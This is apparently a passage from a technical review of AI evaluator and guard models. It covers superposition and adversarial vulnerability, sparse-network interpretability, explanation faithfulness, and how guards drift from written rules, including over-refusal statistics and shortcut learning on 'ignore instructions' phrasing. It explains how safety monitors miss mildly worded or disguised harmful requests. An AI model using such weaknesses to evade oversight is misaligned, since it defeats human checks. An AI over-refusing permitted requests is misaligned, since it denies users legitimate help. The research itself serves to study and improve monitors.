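Making a rare feature share dimensions with others causes little error during training, because it seldom appears alongside them. In use, the evaluator may encounter combinations of features that its training data lacked, and someone trying to get past it can supply them on purpose. Developers can counter this by adding examples of the rare harm or giving mistakes on it more weight, but total capacity is fixed, so other features then lose some. Reserving one dimension out of 500 for a catastrophic harm takes only a small share of that capacity, but reserving one for each of several hundred harms would leave little room for the context that distinguishes them from harmless text.

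### How much overlap a small network must accept

There is a limit to how far apart m directions can be in d dimensions. Shi and colleagues give the classical lower bound on the total squared overlap. Dividing it by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives a bound on the typical overlap, measured as a root mean square:

root-mean-square overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

For 1,000 features, the bound is about 0.095 when d is 100 and about 0.032 when d is 500.

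Suppose an evaluator reads its "forbidden content" direction and flags any input whose reading is above 0.5. Forbidden content has strength 1 when present. Every input also contains ten other features at strength 1, each as likely to push the reading up as down. The interference from these features then has a standard deviation of √10 times the typical overlap.

| | 100 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
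|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible typical overlap | 0.095 | 0.032 |
| Standard deviation of the interference | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Harmless inputs flagged | about 5% | fewer than 1 in a million |
| Harmful inputs missed | about 5% | fewer than 1 in a million |

These figures are illustrative, and the last two rows assume that the interference follows a normal distribution. A direct count gives a similar answer. If every overlap were exactly 0.095 in size, a false alarm would require at least eight of the ten overlaps to be positive, which happens 5.5% of the time. With overlaps of 0.032, the interference from ten features could not reach 0.5 even if all the overlaps were positive.

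If 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges were harmful, the smaller evaluator would catch 95 of them and raise about 48,000 false alarms. Raising its threshold to 0.93 would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, but would also reduce recall to about 60%. The larger evaluator would miss almost none of the harmful exchanges at that same false positive rate.

The directions in this example are as well spaced as they can be. If they were random, the typical overlap would be about 0.10 in the smaller network, which would flag about 5.7% of harmless inputs, and about 0.045 in the larger, which would flag about 0.02%. A trained network might do better than this example, because training can give overlapping directions to features that rarely appear together.

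The evaluator might also do worse, because real features don't push its reading up and down at random. A question about pesticides involves many related features, and if most of them overlap with "forbidden content" in the same direction, their effects add up. Ten overlaps of 0.095 that all push upwards produce a reading of 0.95, almost as high as that of forbidden content. This is one possible cause of over-blocking by guard models, alongside flaws in their training data.

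### Experiments on overlap and error

If interference causes mistakes, networks with more features per dimension should be easier to fool. Elhage and colleagues tested their toy networks with small changes to the input, chosen to cause mistakes. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to these changes, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

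Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the test with stronger changes on networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a clear dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. The arrangement of the features therefore matters as well as their number. They also tested the reverse effect by including altered inputs in the training data, and found that the networks then stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the one with ordinary training had about twice as much interference.

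The most direct evidence comes from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They designed a task in which each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress the input into a narrow layer before it answers, so Stevinson and colleagues could set the number of features per dimension by changing the number of classes or the width of the layer. They could also recalculate the right answer after changing an input, so they knew whether the network had made a mistake or the right answer had changed.

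The table gives the share of inputs that the network classified correctly after small, deliberately chosen changes.

| Features per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of width 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Layer of width 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy fell steeply at both widths. At two or more features per dimension, the wider layer was more accurate at the same ratio, which fits the bound on overlap. With four features per dimension, the lowest possible typical overlap is 0.65 for a width of 2 and 0.40 for a width of 5.

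When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to one another. In 1,000 attempts, no change to an input altered the network's answer without also altering the right answer. Accuracy was still below 100%, perhaps because the figure includes inputs the network misclassified before any change.

Stevinson and colleagues also forced the direction for one class to stay at right angles to the others. Changes that made the network confuse the other classes did not affect the evidence for that class. This suggests developers could protect a critical concept by reserving a direction for it, although the researchers did not test this in a language model.

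Similar training data can also give separate networks the same weaknesses. When the data strongly constrained which features appeared together, networks with different random starting points arranged their features almost identically, and 98% of the inputs that fooled one network also fooled another. When the features were unrelated, only 5% did. Two evaluators trained on similar examples might therefore share errors caused by interference, which would limit the value of adding a second one.

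The results for image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of several classifiers and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how a successful change would affect the classes not directly involved. On a ten-class image dataset, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions in the layer and 0.16 with ten, so overlap explained the pattern of errors well when the layer was very narrow.

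Widening the layer hardly protected these classifiers, however. Going from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy from about 58% to 89% on unaltered images, but only from 11.5% to 13.8% on deliberately altered ones. Most of the vulnerability must have come from something else, possibly including superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary for it.

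Other evidence from realistic networks is indirect, because researchers cannot count the features in them. Gorton and Lewis used a substitute measure on ResNet18, a standard image classifier, and found signs of less superposition in versions trained to resist altered inputs. Shi and colleagues point to a 2025 study by Bereska and colleagues that used a different measure. It found that the number of features can rise as networks become more robust.

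All these experiments used toy networks or image classifiers, not guard models. They also measured worst-case changes to the input, whereas most text an evaluator processes in ordinary use isn't designed to fool it. The results support the claim that overlap can cause wrong verdicts, but they can't show how many of a real guard model's mistakes come from overlap.

### Why a smaller evaluator needs a narrower task

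Superposition gives a reason to expect a smaller evaluator to follow its written rule less closely, whereas supporters of small evaluators expect limited capacity to keep it close. If a developer shrinks an evaluator but still needs it to handle the same set of concepts, the directions that represent those concepts have to overlap more, and the evaluator's reading of each concept picks up more interference from the others. The smaller evaluator can judge as precisely as before only if the developer also narrows its task.

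Narrowing the task reduces interference because the network has fewer features to represent and because fewer of them are present in each input. The second effect matters more. In the earlier example, cutting the number of features from 1,000 to 200 in the 100-dimensional network lowers the typical overlap only from 0.095 to 0.071. With ten other features still present in each input, the evaluator would flag about 1.3% of harmless inputs. If the narrower task also means that only two other features are present at a time, the standard deviation of the interference falls to 0.10, the same as in the network with 500 dimensions.

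The total number of features matters less because typical overlap levels off near 1/√d. In 100 dimensions, going from 1,000 to 10,000 features raises the bound only from 0.095 to 0.0995. Garg and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a more general result, which Shi and colleagues review. If a single fixed linear calculation must read every feature accurately whichever k of them are present, the width it needs grows roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

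A narrow rule is therefore not enough to limit the features an evaluator needs if its inputs remain broad. An evaluator that reads only orders for synthetic DNA needs a small range of features. But one that checks every chatbot conversation for chemical weapons alone still encounters pest control, war history, crime fiction and school chemistry, and it needs features for these topics to recognise harmless conversations.

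To enforce a rule, a network also has to compute with the features the rule mentions, as well as store them. For example, to apply a rule about adult doses for children, it has to compute a new feature from two stored ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit that compares the network widths needed for storage and computation. If few features are present at once, the width needed to store m features grows only with log m. To be able to compute any chosen list of m pairwise combinations, a network with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(m log m). When m is one million, these expressions come to about 20 and about 4,500, leaving out constant factors.

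That bound applies to a design that developers could set up for any such list. A network built for one particular list can be much smaller. This is some help to people who want a small evaluator with a fixed set of rules, but less to a developer who wants one small design that can enforce whatever rules a customer writes.

Making an evaluator larger doesn't guarantee less interference. Stevinson and colleagues note that larger language models also learn more concepts, so their features still compete for space. They cite evidence that larger models tend to be only slightly better at resisting deliberate attacks.

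A network can also use fewer dimensions than its layers provide. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with 384 dimensions under increasing weight decay, a technique that keeps a network's weights small. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the signs of interference grew stronger. A developer could therefore make an evaluator's features overlap more without changing its parameter count.

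### Whether large language models are in superposition

The argument so far depends on superposition being common in the language models that serve as evaluators. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Much of the evidence for it comes from polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would other causes.

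Scherlis and colleagues mention rotation as one alternative. Two features can lie at right angles without lining up with individual neurons, just as north-east and north-west are at right angles but each mixes north with east or west. Every neuron then responds to both features, although the features don't interfere with each other.

Polysemantic neurons may also be an accident of training. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues, which found them in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues explain that random starting weights can lead several features to share a neuron, and that training may then fail to separate them. They add that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

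A simple count supports superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, an open language model, uses 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the tokens' directions in its output layer can't all be at right angles. The argument is weaker for a guard model that chooses among a dozen categories of harm, because its output layer has far more dimensions than categories. Any shortage of dimensions would have to be in the layers that represent the content of the text.

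Evidence about how models improve with size also fits the hypothesis. If interference between token directions accounts for much of a language model's error, the error should fall roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted an exponent of 0.91 to open language models, close to the predicted 1. They caution that the match supports a particular interpretation of the output layer and doesn't identify what drives the improvement in the rest of the network.

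In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) found interference between features with unrelated meanings in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. The tool they used to estimate the features assigns 32,768 directions to each layer it examines. Each layer has far fewer dimensions than that, so some overlap was bound to appear.

The cause of mixed neurons affects which evaluator to choose. If features overlap because the network has too little room for them, a wider network or a narrower task should sharpen the verdicts. If the overlap is left over from the starting weights, extra width may not remove it. If the features are merely rotated, the verdicts may already be sharp, and the mixed neurons are a problem only for people who try to read them one at a time. Barez and colleagues also say that ordinary network designs permit superposition but don't require it.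 Developers can discourage it by training sparse networks, in which few connections or neurons take part in each calculation.

Interference makes a network less accurate and harder to inspect. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections between features that arise only because the features share space. They consider these connections a central issue for explaining a model's behaviour in general, not just its response to one example.

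## Whether smaller evaluators are easier to inspect and more faithful in their explanations

The evidence does not show that smaller evaluators are generally easier to inspect or more faithful in their explanations. A small evaluator has fewer parts to examine than a large one, and some experiments suggest that its explanations better reflect how it reached its answers. If these advantages held generally, people could check a small evaluator by reading its network or its explanations.

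### Small networks and sparse networks

A small network can still be hard to interpret. In an ordinary, dense network, nearly all the weights (the strengths of the connections) are nonzero, so each neuron receives many signals. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, forcing most weights to be exactly zero.

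Training starts with a dense network. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during training, down to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes it large enough. With so few connections, the network gains little by spreading one concept over many neurons.

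Gao and colleagues then looked for circuits, where a circuit is the smallest part of a network that can still do a given task. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They gave every neuron and every channel that carries information between layers an on-off switch. Switching a part off froze it at its average activation, so it no longer carried any information about the particular input. They then searched automatically for the smallest set of parts that kept the error on the task below a fixed level.

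Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the model was using those parts. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from one place in the text to another) carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

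Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a model's mistakes. One model judged how deeply a list was nested by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model, and it did. Very long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Someone inspecting an evaluator would want to make this kind of prediction about which inputs will get past it.

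Gao and colleagues also varied a network's total size and its number of nonzero weights separately. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size made its circuits smaller but made it worse at predicting code. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and improved its predictions. With the same number of connections, a wider network has fewer per neuron. One million connections average 1,000 per neuron across 1,000 neurons, but only 10 across 100,000. The wider network also has less need for superposition. A developer who wants a readable evaluator may therefore do better with a large, sparse network than with a small, dense one.

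Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, reached a similar conclusion by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to describe what those places shared. For the description to pass, restoring the weight only where the description applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else could undo no more than 25%. The description also had to apply to no more than half of the text and still work on new text.

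| Model | Type | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | Sparse | 15.0% |
| Model trained on simple stories | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Same design, trained on the same stories | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

Pythia-70m is tiny for a language model, yet it had the lowest share of readable weights. Its score would have been 12.0% if each description had been tested only on the text that inspired it, so an inspection that doesn't test descriptions on other text can seem far more successful than it is. Even in the best sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't fully explain what the weight does.

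### The price of a readable evaluator

A sparse evaluator would be readable, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This weakens one of the best arguments for small evaluators, which is that they need little computing power to run.

Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that this limit remained and that training still took a lot of compute. Networks can be larger if they are less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes networks of about 416 million parameters in which 25% to 90% of the weights are zero. Even at 90%, about 42 million nonzero weights remain, and each neuron keeps a far larger share of its connections than in a network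 that keeps 1 weight in 1,000.

The tasks studied so far are also much simpler than an evaluator's. A rule such as "flag any reply that helps someone commit fraud" involves many more concepts than a rule about quotation marks. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day, and some neurons in their more complex circuits still took part in several tasks. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, which people might need automated tools to understand.

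Sparse models might still help people inspect a capable dense evaluator. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. They suggest training such a sparse partner on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as refusal or deception. A developer could then keep the strong evaluator and train sparse models only for the behaviours that most need inspection. The published tests cover two simple coding tasks, so it is too early to know whether this would work for judgements about harm.

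### How researchers measure explanation faithfulness

Most evaluators are too large and dense to read in this way, so people often rely on the reasons an evaluator states. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal from explanatory faithfulness. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it. A developer who hopes to catch an evaluator's mistakes by reading its reasoning before the verdict needs this kind of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is the accuracy of the stated reasons, even if the model wrote them after answering, and it matters to a user who wants to know why an evaluator blocked a message.

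Researchers measure causal faithfulness by altering a model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes two such tests. One cut the chain of thought short after each sentence, and the other inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need that part of the reasoning. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% on school science questions.

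They compared model sizes using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A high share counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, later applied this measure to three families of open models.

Other researchers change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change. Siegel and colleagues inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question. In one case, after they added "greyish" before "building", a large model went from 99.8% confidence in one answer to 93.8% confidence in another, but its explanation didn't mention the word. A model could mention every influential word by repeating the whole question, so a good measure must also penalise mentions of words that made no difference.

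Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words, one at a time, into an evaluator's input, and 50 of them change its verdict. Its explanations mention 30 of those 50 words (60%) and 95 of the 950 that had no effect (10%). The correlation between whether a word changed the verdict and whether it was mentioned is 0.33. If half of the 1,000 words had changed the verdict, the same two rates would give a correlation of 0.52. To remove this dependence on the share of influential words, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations of different lengths and combined the two rates into a score from 0.5 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

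In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave models a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. Young measured how often a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, counting only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.

Another way to test whether a model understands its own verdict is to have it edit the text so that the verdict changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models classify a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to flip its verdict, and classified the edited version. The score is the share of verdicts that flipped.

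Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Other models then predict its answer for a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

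If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, and the score is 30%.

### What the studies found about model size

| Study | Measure | Models and parameter counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Answer changes when the model reasons first | One family, 810 million to 175 billion | 13 billion was best on six of eight tasks |
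| Bentham and colleagues | Same, corrected for a preference for certain letters | Three families, 70 million to 70 billion | Small models looked much less unfaithful after the correction |
| Siegel and colleagues | Explanation mentions the inserted words that mattered | 75 models, 500 million to 72 billion | Larger models were better within each family |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explanation helps others predict the model's answers | 18 models, open and proprietary | Score rose with size in two open families, with no clear trend in proprietary models |
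| Young | Reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | 12 models, 7 billion to 685 billion | Almost no link with size (R² = 0.07) |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Model's own edit flips its verdict | 10 models, 1 billion to 72 billion | Up 11.9 percentage points per doubling of size |

R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to another accounts for. Mayne and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one with mixed results and one in which larger models were less faithful.

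The main evidence for small models is the 2023 result, and the measure behind it has a serious weakness. A model that can answer without written reasoning will give the same answer with it, and the measure then counts the reasoning as unfaithful. Suppose a large evaluator immediately identifies a dose recommended in a reply as dangerous, and gives that as its explanation. The explanation is accurate, but the measure would count it as unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful. Their experiment with sums fits this account, since models depended less on their reasoning when the models were larger or the sums were easier.

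The measure can mislead in the other direction for small models. Bentham and colleagues found that models too weak for a task often choose the same letter whatever the question, so their answers match with and without reasoning. To correct for this, they divided the share of matching answers by the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter when the options are shuffled. Suppose a weak model and a strong one each give the same answer with and without reasoning 90% of the time. The weak model also picks the same letter after 90% of the shuffles, so its corrected score is 1. The strong model follows the right answer to its new position and picks the same letter only 30% of the time, so its score is 3.

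After the correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in unfaithfulness, up from 2.5%. The example suggests that the correction creates part of this link, because it raises the score of any model that follows the content of the options. Bentham and colleagues did find that larger Llama 2 models depended less on their reasoning, with or without the correction, but they doubt that changes in a model's answer are a good measure of faithfulness.

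*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that smaller models rely more on the last part of their reasoning, while larger ones are more sensitive to earlier steps. It notes that the larger models may be reasoning better or may have memorised more answers. A small evaluator that copies its verdict from its last sentence would pass a faithfulness test that removes that sentence and checks whether the verdict changes, even if the earlier steps did not affect the verdict.

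### Where the gains from size level off

In most studies, larger models give more faithful explanations, but the improvement seems to be concentrated at the small end of the size range. Kalyvas and colleagues' figure of 11.9 points per doubling is an average over the whole range. The table below averages their results over three ways of prompting the Llama models.

| Llama model | Film reviews: verdicts flipped | Logical inference: verdicts flipped |
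|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4% | 20% |
| 3 billion | 46% | 23% |
| 8 billion | 90% | 63% |
| 70 billion | 89% | 89% |

The gain stopped at 8 billion parameters on film reviews but continued beyond that on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The Qwen models in the same study improved little or not at all between 32 and 72 billion parameters. The size a model needs to explain its answers therefore seems to depend on how hard the task is, which would give a small evaluator its best chance on simple rules.

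Some of the gain may come from better editing, because a model could identify why it called a review negative and still be bad at rewriting it. Prompting can also make an explanation more convincing to people but less accurate about the model. When researchers told models to name the important words before editing, the edits matched human judgements of the relevant evidence more closely but were often less successful at changing the model's verdict.

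Mayne and colleagues found a similar levelling off without asking models to edit anything. They counted an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. The rate fell from 15.1% of cases with the smallest Qwen 3 model (600 million parameters) to 7.4% with the 32-billion version. Size made less difference among proprietary models. The rate was 8.4% for GPT-5 nano and 7.7% for the much stronger GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash.

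Strong models can still give misleading reasons. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

A model's own explanations also helped observers more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some access to their own decision process that outsiders lack. If so, a developer cannot fully make up for a small evaluator's poor explanations by having a larger model explain the evaluator's verdicts.

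Young's result, which seems to be the clearest evidence that size is irrelevant, depends on how parameters are counted. Several of the models use only some of their parameters for each word. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, for example, has 685 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and Young compared faithfulness with this smaller, "active" number. Repeating the calculation with total parameters, for the 11 models whose size is public, gives an R² of about 0.55, so Young's figure of 0.07 is weak evidence that size has no effect. The higher figure doesn't prove that size makes models more faithful, because the largest models come from a few companies and may differ in their training.

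The choice of classifier matters too. Young used one language model as the main judge of whether the reasoning acknowledged a hint, and also tried a combination of keyword rules and three other models. The overall rate was 69.7% with the single judge and 82.6% with the combination. For two closely related OLMo models, the change of method reversed the effect of size:

| Model | Single judge | Keywords and three judges |
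|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-3.1, 32 billion | 81.0% | 71.9% |

Differences between models of the same size were also large. With the single judge, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model acknowledged hints 81.0% of the time, while QwQ, which is the same size, did so 56.3% of the time. A developer choosing an evaluator for its explanations would learn more from testing the candidates than from comparing their parameter counts.

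### Evidence from models that judge or refuse

None of the six studies in the comparison tested models as evaluators of another AI system. The closest is Mayne and colleagues' study, in which models made yes-or-no decisions about patients, employees and moral dilemmas. These decisions resemble an evaluator's verdicts in form. Siegel and colleagues point out that an accurate model can be both honest and convincing on common-sense questions, because its real reason is usually one that people would approve of. An evaluator, however, might rely on something it should ignore, such as a writer's dialect, and then give a more acceptable reason.

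Young's results show which influences a model is likely to leave out of its reasoning. The reasoning acknowledged hints based on improper access to the answers 79.4% of the time, a supposed expert's opinion 53.9% of the time, and the model's own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. An evaluator that reads "a doctor has approved this advice" in a reply might pass the reply without mentioning the doctor. Explanations written for users may omit even more. In a rougher, keyword-based count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

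A few researchers have begun to study judges directly. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a language model used as a judge invents reasons for its verdicts. In the proposed test, the judge assesses summaries of the same document, some written by language models and some assembled by older software that extracts sentences. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests explanations of denied requests, which is much like explaining why an evaluator blocked something. Twenty models wrote the explanations, and an exact check determined whether changing the facts named in each would get the request approved.

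The same study tested three language models as judges of these explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of explanations and could barely tell useful ones from the rest, scoring between 0.56 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67. The last two are close in size, so a developer could not have used parameter count to decide which one to trust.

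## How an evaluator comes to enforce a rule other than the one written

An evaluator model usually learns its rule from examples, so the rule it enforces can differ from the written one. The learned rule may be broader and block harmless requests that share the written rule's vocabulary. This overgeneralisation is what users experience as over-refusal. The learned rule may also be too narrow, sometimes in the same evaluator, and catch only violations that resemble the training data in style.

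Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, give the example of a rule that a shop's chatbot may authorise returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days. Breaking such a rule can be expensive. They mention that Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake.

### From the text to labelled examples

Even this short rule is unclear about whether "authorise" covers a return that the chatbot tried to approve but the shop's software rejected. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, point out that a ban on attempting an action and a ban on completing it can lead to different verdicts on the same failed attempt. If the wording doesn't settle which is meant, whoever labels the training examples decides, perhaps without noticing.

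Another language model often labels the examples used to train an evaluator. Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and removed the ambiguous ones. Language models then wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and GPT-4o labelled each conversation against one rule at a time. People who reviewed 743 of the harder training examples agreed with 92.6% of the labels. An evaluator that reproduced every label would still disagree with the reviewers on about 7% of these examples.

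The choice of examples matters as much as the labels. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to stop a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons. Their "constitution" lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model writes training examples for both. The researchers consider the permitted list essential for limiting over-refusal. For the shop, that list would include explaining the returns policy and turning down a late return.

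### How training finds a shortcut

Training favours any pattern that separates the two kinds of example, whether or not the written rule mentions it. Suppose the shop trains a classifier on 1,000 conversations:

| | Contains the word "refund" | Doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 450 | 50 |
| Keeps the rule | 25 | 475 |

A classifier that looks only for the word "refund" gets 925 of the 1,000 right without checking any dates. Suppose the shop has 10,000 real conversations. Customers mention refunds in 2,000 of them, and the chatbot breaks the rule in 20, of which 18 contain the word. The classifier catches those 18 violations and raises 1,982 false alarms. It is both too broad and too narrow, since it blocks ordinary talk about refunds and misses the two late returns that the chatbot approved in other words.

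*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes this problem in training data for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Phrases such as "ignore instructions" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones. The trained model then misses attacks that avoid these phrases and rejects harmless text that includes them. Interference between overlapping features could cause similar errors, but a network with room for every feature could still learn to rely on these phrases.

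One remedy is to add harmless examples that use the same vocabulary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes pairing every harmful subcategory with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. About 48% of the 1.26 million prompts in its full dataset are harmless ones close to a forbidden subject, and 35% are harmful. For the shop, a conversation in which the chatbot approves a return after 90 days would be paired with one in which it politely declines. In a set made entirely of such pairs, the word "refund" would not help an evaluator predict the right verdict. Feng and colleagues also change the right verdict by keeping the conversation fixed and changing the rule, for instance from 60 days to 120.

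The style of the training examples can also narrow the rule a classifier learns. If every approved return in the training data reads "Your return has been authorised", the classifier may not recognise "Sure, just pop it in the post" as an approval. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that language models tend to write prompts that are cleaner and more explicit than real ones, and bases the length and tone of its own prompts on real requests.

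*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured the effect of wording by writing 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had the same written categories of harm throughout, but it flagged 15% of the mildest versions and 94% of the bluntest. Its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless conversations.

### How the threshold changes the rule

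The developer sets the threshold last. If the shop's classifier scores a late return at 0.6 and a polite explanation of the returns policy at 0.7, any threshold that blocks the first also blocks the second.

The way an evaluator applies its threshold can also broaden the rule. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier scores a reply after every token and stops it as soon as one score exceeds the threshold. A reply that begins "I can approve your return" might be stopped before it adds "if you ordered within 60 days". Longer replies also have more chances to exceed the threshold. If each of ten sentences had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the reply would have about a 1% chance of one.

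*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an OpenAI model that reads a written policy before it reaches a verdict. So many of the model's scores were close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was within 0.00000001 of 1. At that threshold, some verdicts changed between runs even though the policy and the text were identical.

### How often evaluators block harmless requests

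Measurements of over-refusal from 2025 and 2026 vary widely, partly because they use different harmless requests. XSTest consists largely of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "killing" a computer process, an example given in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026). OR-Bench is another collection of prompts that often trigger needless refusals. *PGuard* (2026) used both collections and also measured how often its guard models blocked real, harmless traffic. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counted refusals by either the guard model or the chatbot behind it.

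| Evaluator | Harmless requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8% |
| *PGuard*, one variant | XSTest and OR-Bench, average | 6.1% |
| *PGuard*, other variants | XSTest and OR-Bench, average | 13.6% to 15.4% |
| 8-billion-parameter guard in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | 400 OR-Bench prompts | 35% |
| *PGuard*, averages for its variants | Real text queries | 3.7% to 5.1% |
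| Sharma and colleagues | Real traffic to Claude | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |

The figures for real traffic better reflect what ordinary users experience. Out of a million harmless queries, the PGuard models would block between 37,000 and 51,000, while Sharma and colleagues' classifiers would add about 3,800 refusals. Those classifiers enforce a much narrower rule, covering only chemical weapons, whereas PGuard covers harmful content in general, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better. It does suggest that over-refusal can be rare when the rule is narrow and the training data describes what is allowed.

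### The November 2025 test of ten guard models

If guard models learn the style of their training data, they should do worse on unfamiliar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with ten guard models and 1,445 prompts. The set combined 1,300 prompts from public collections, which developers may have used in training, with 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a professional setting, such as a security audit or a research project.

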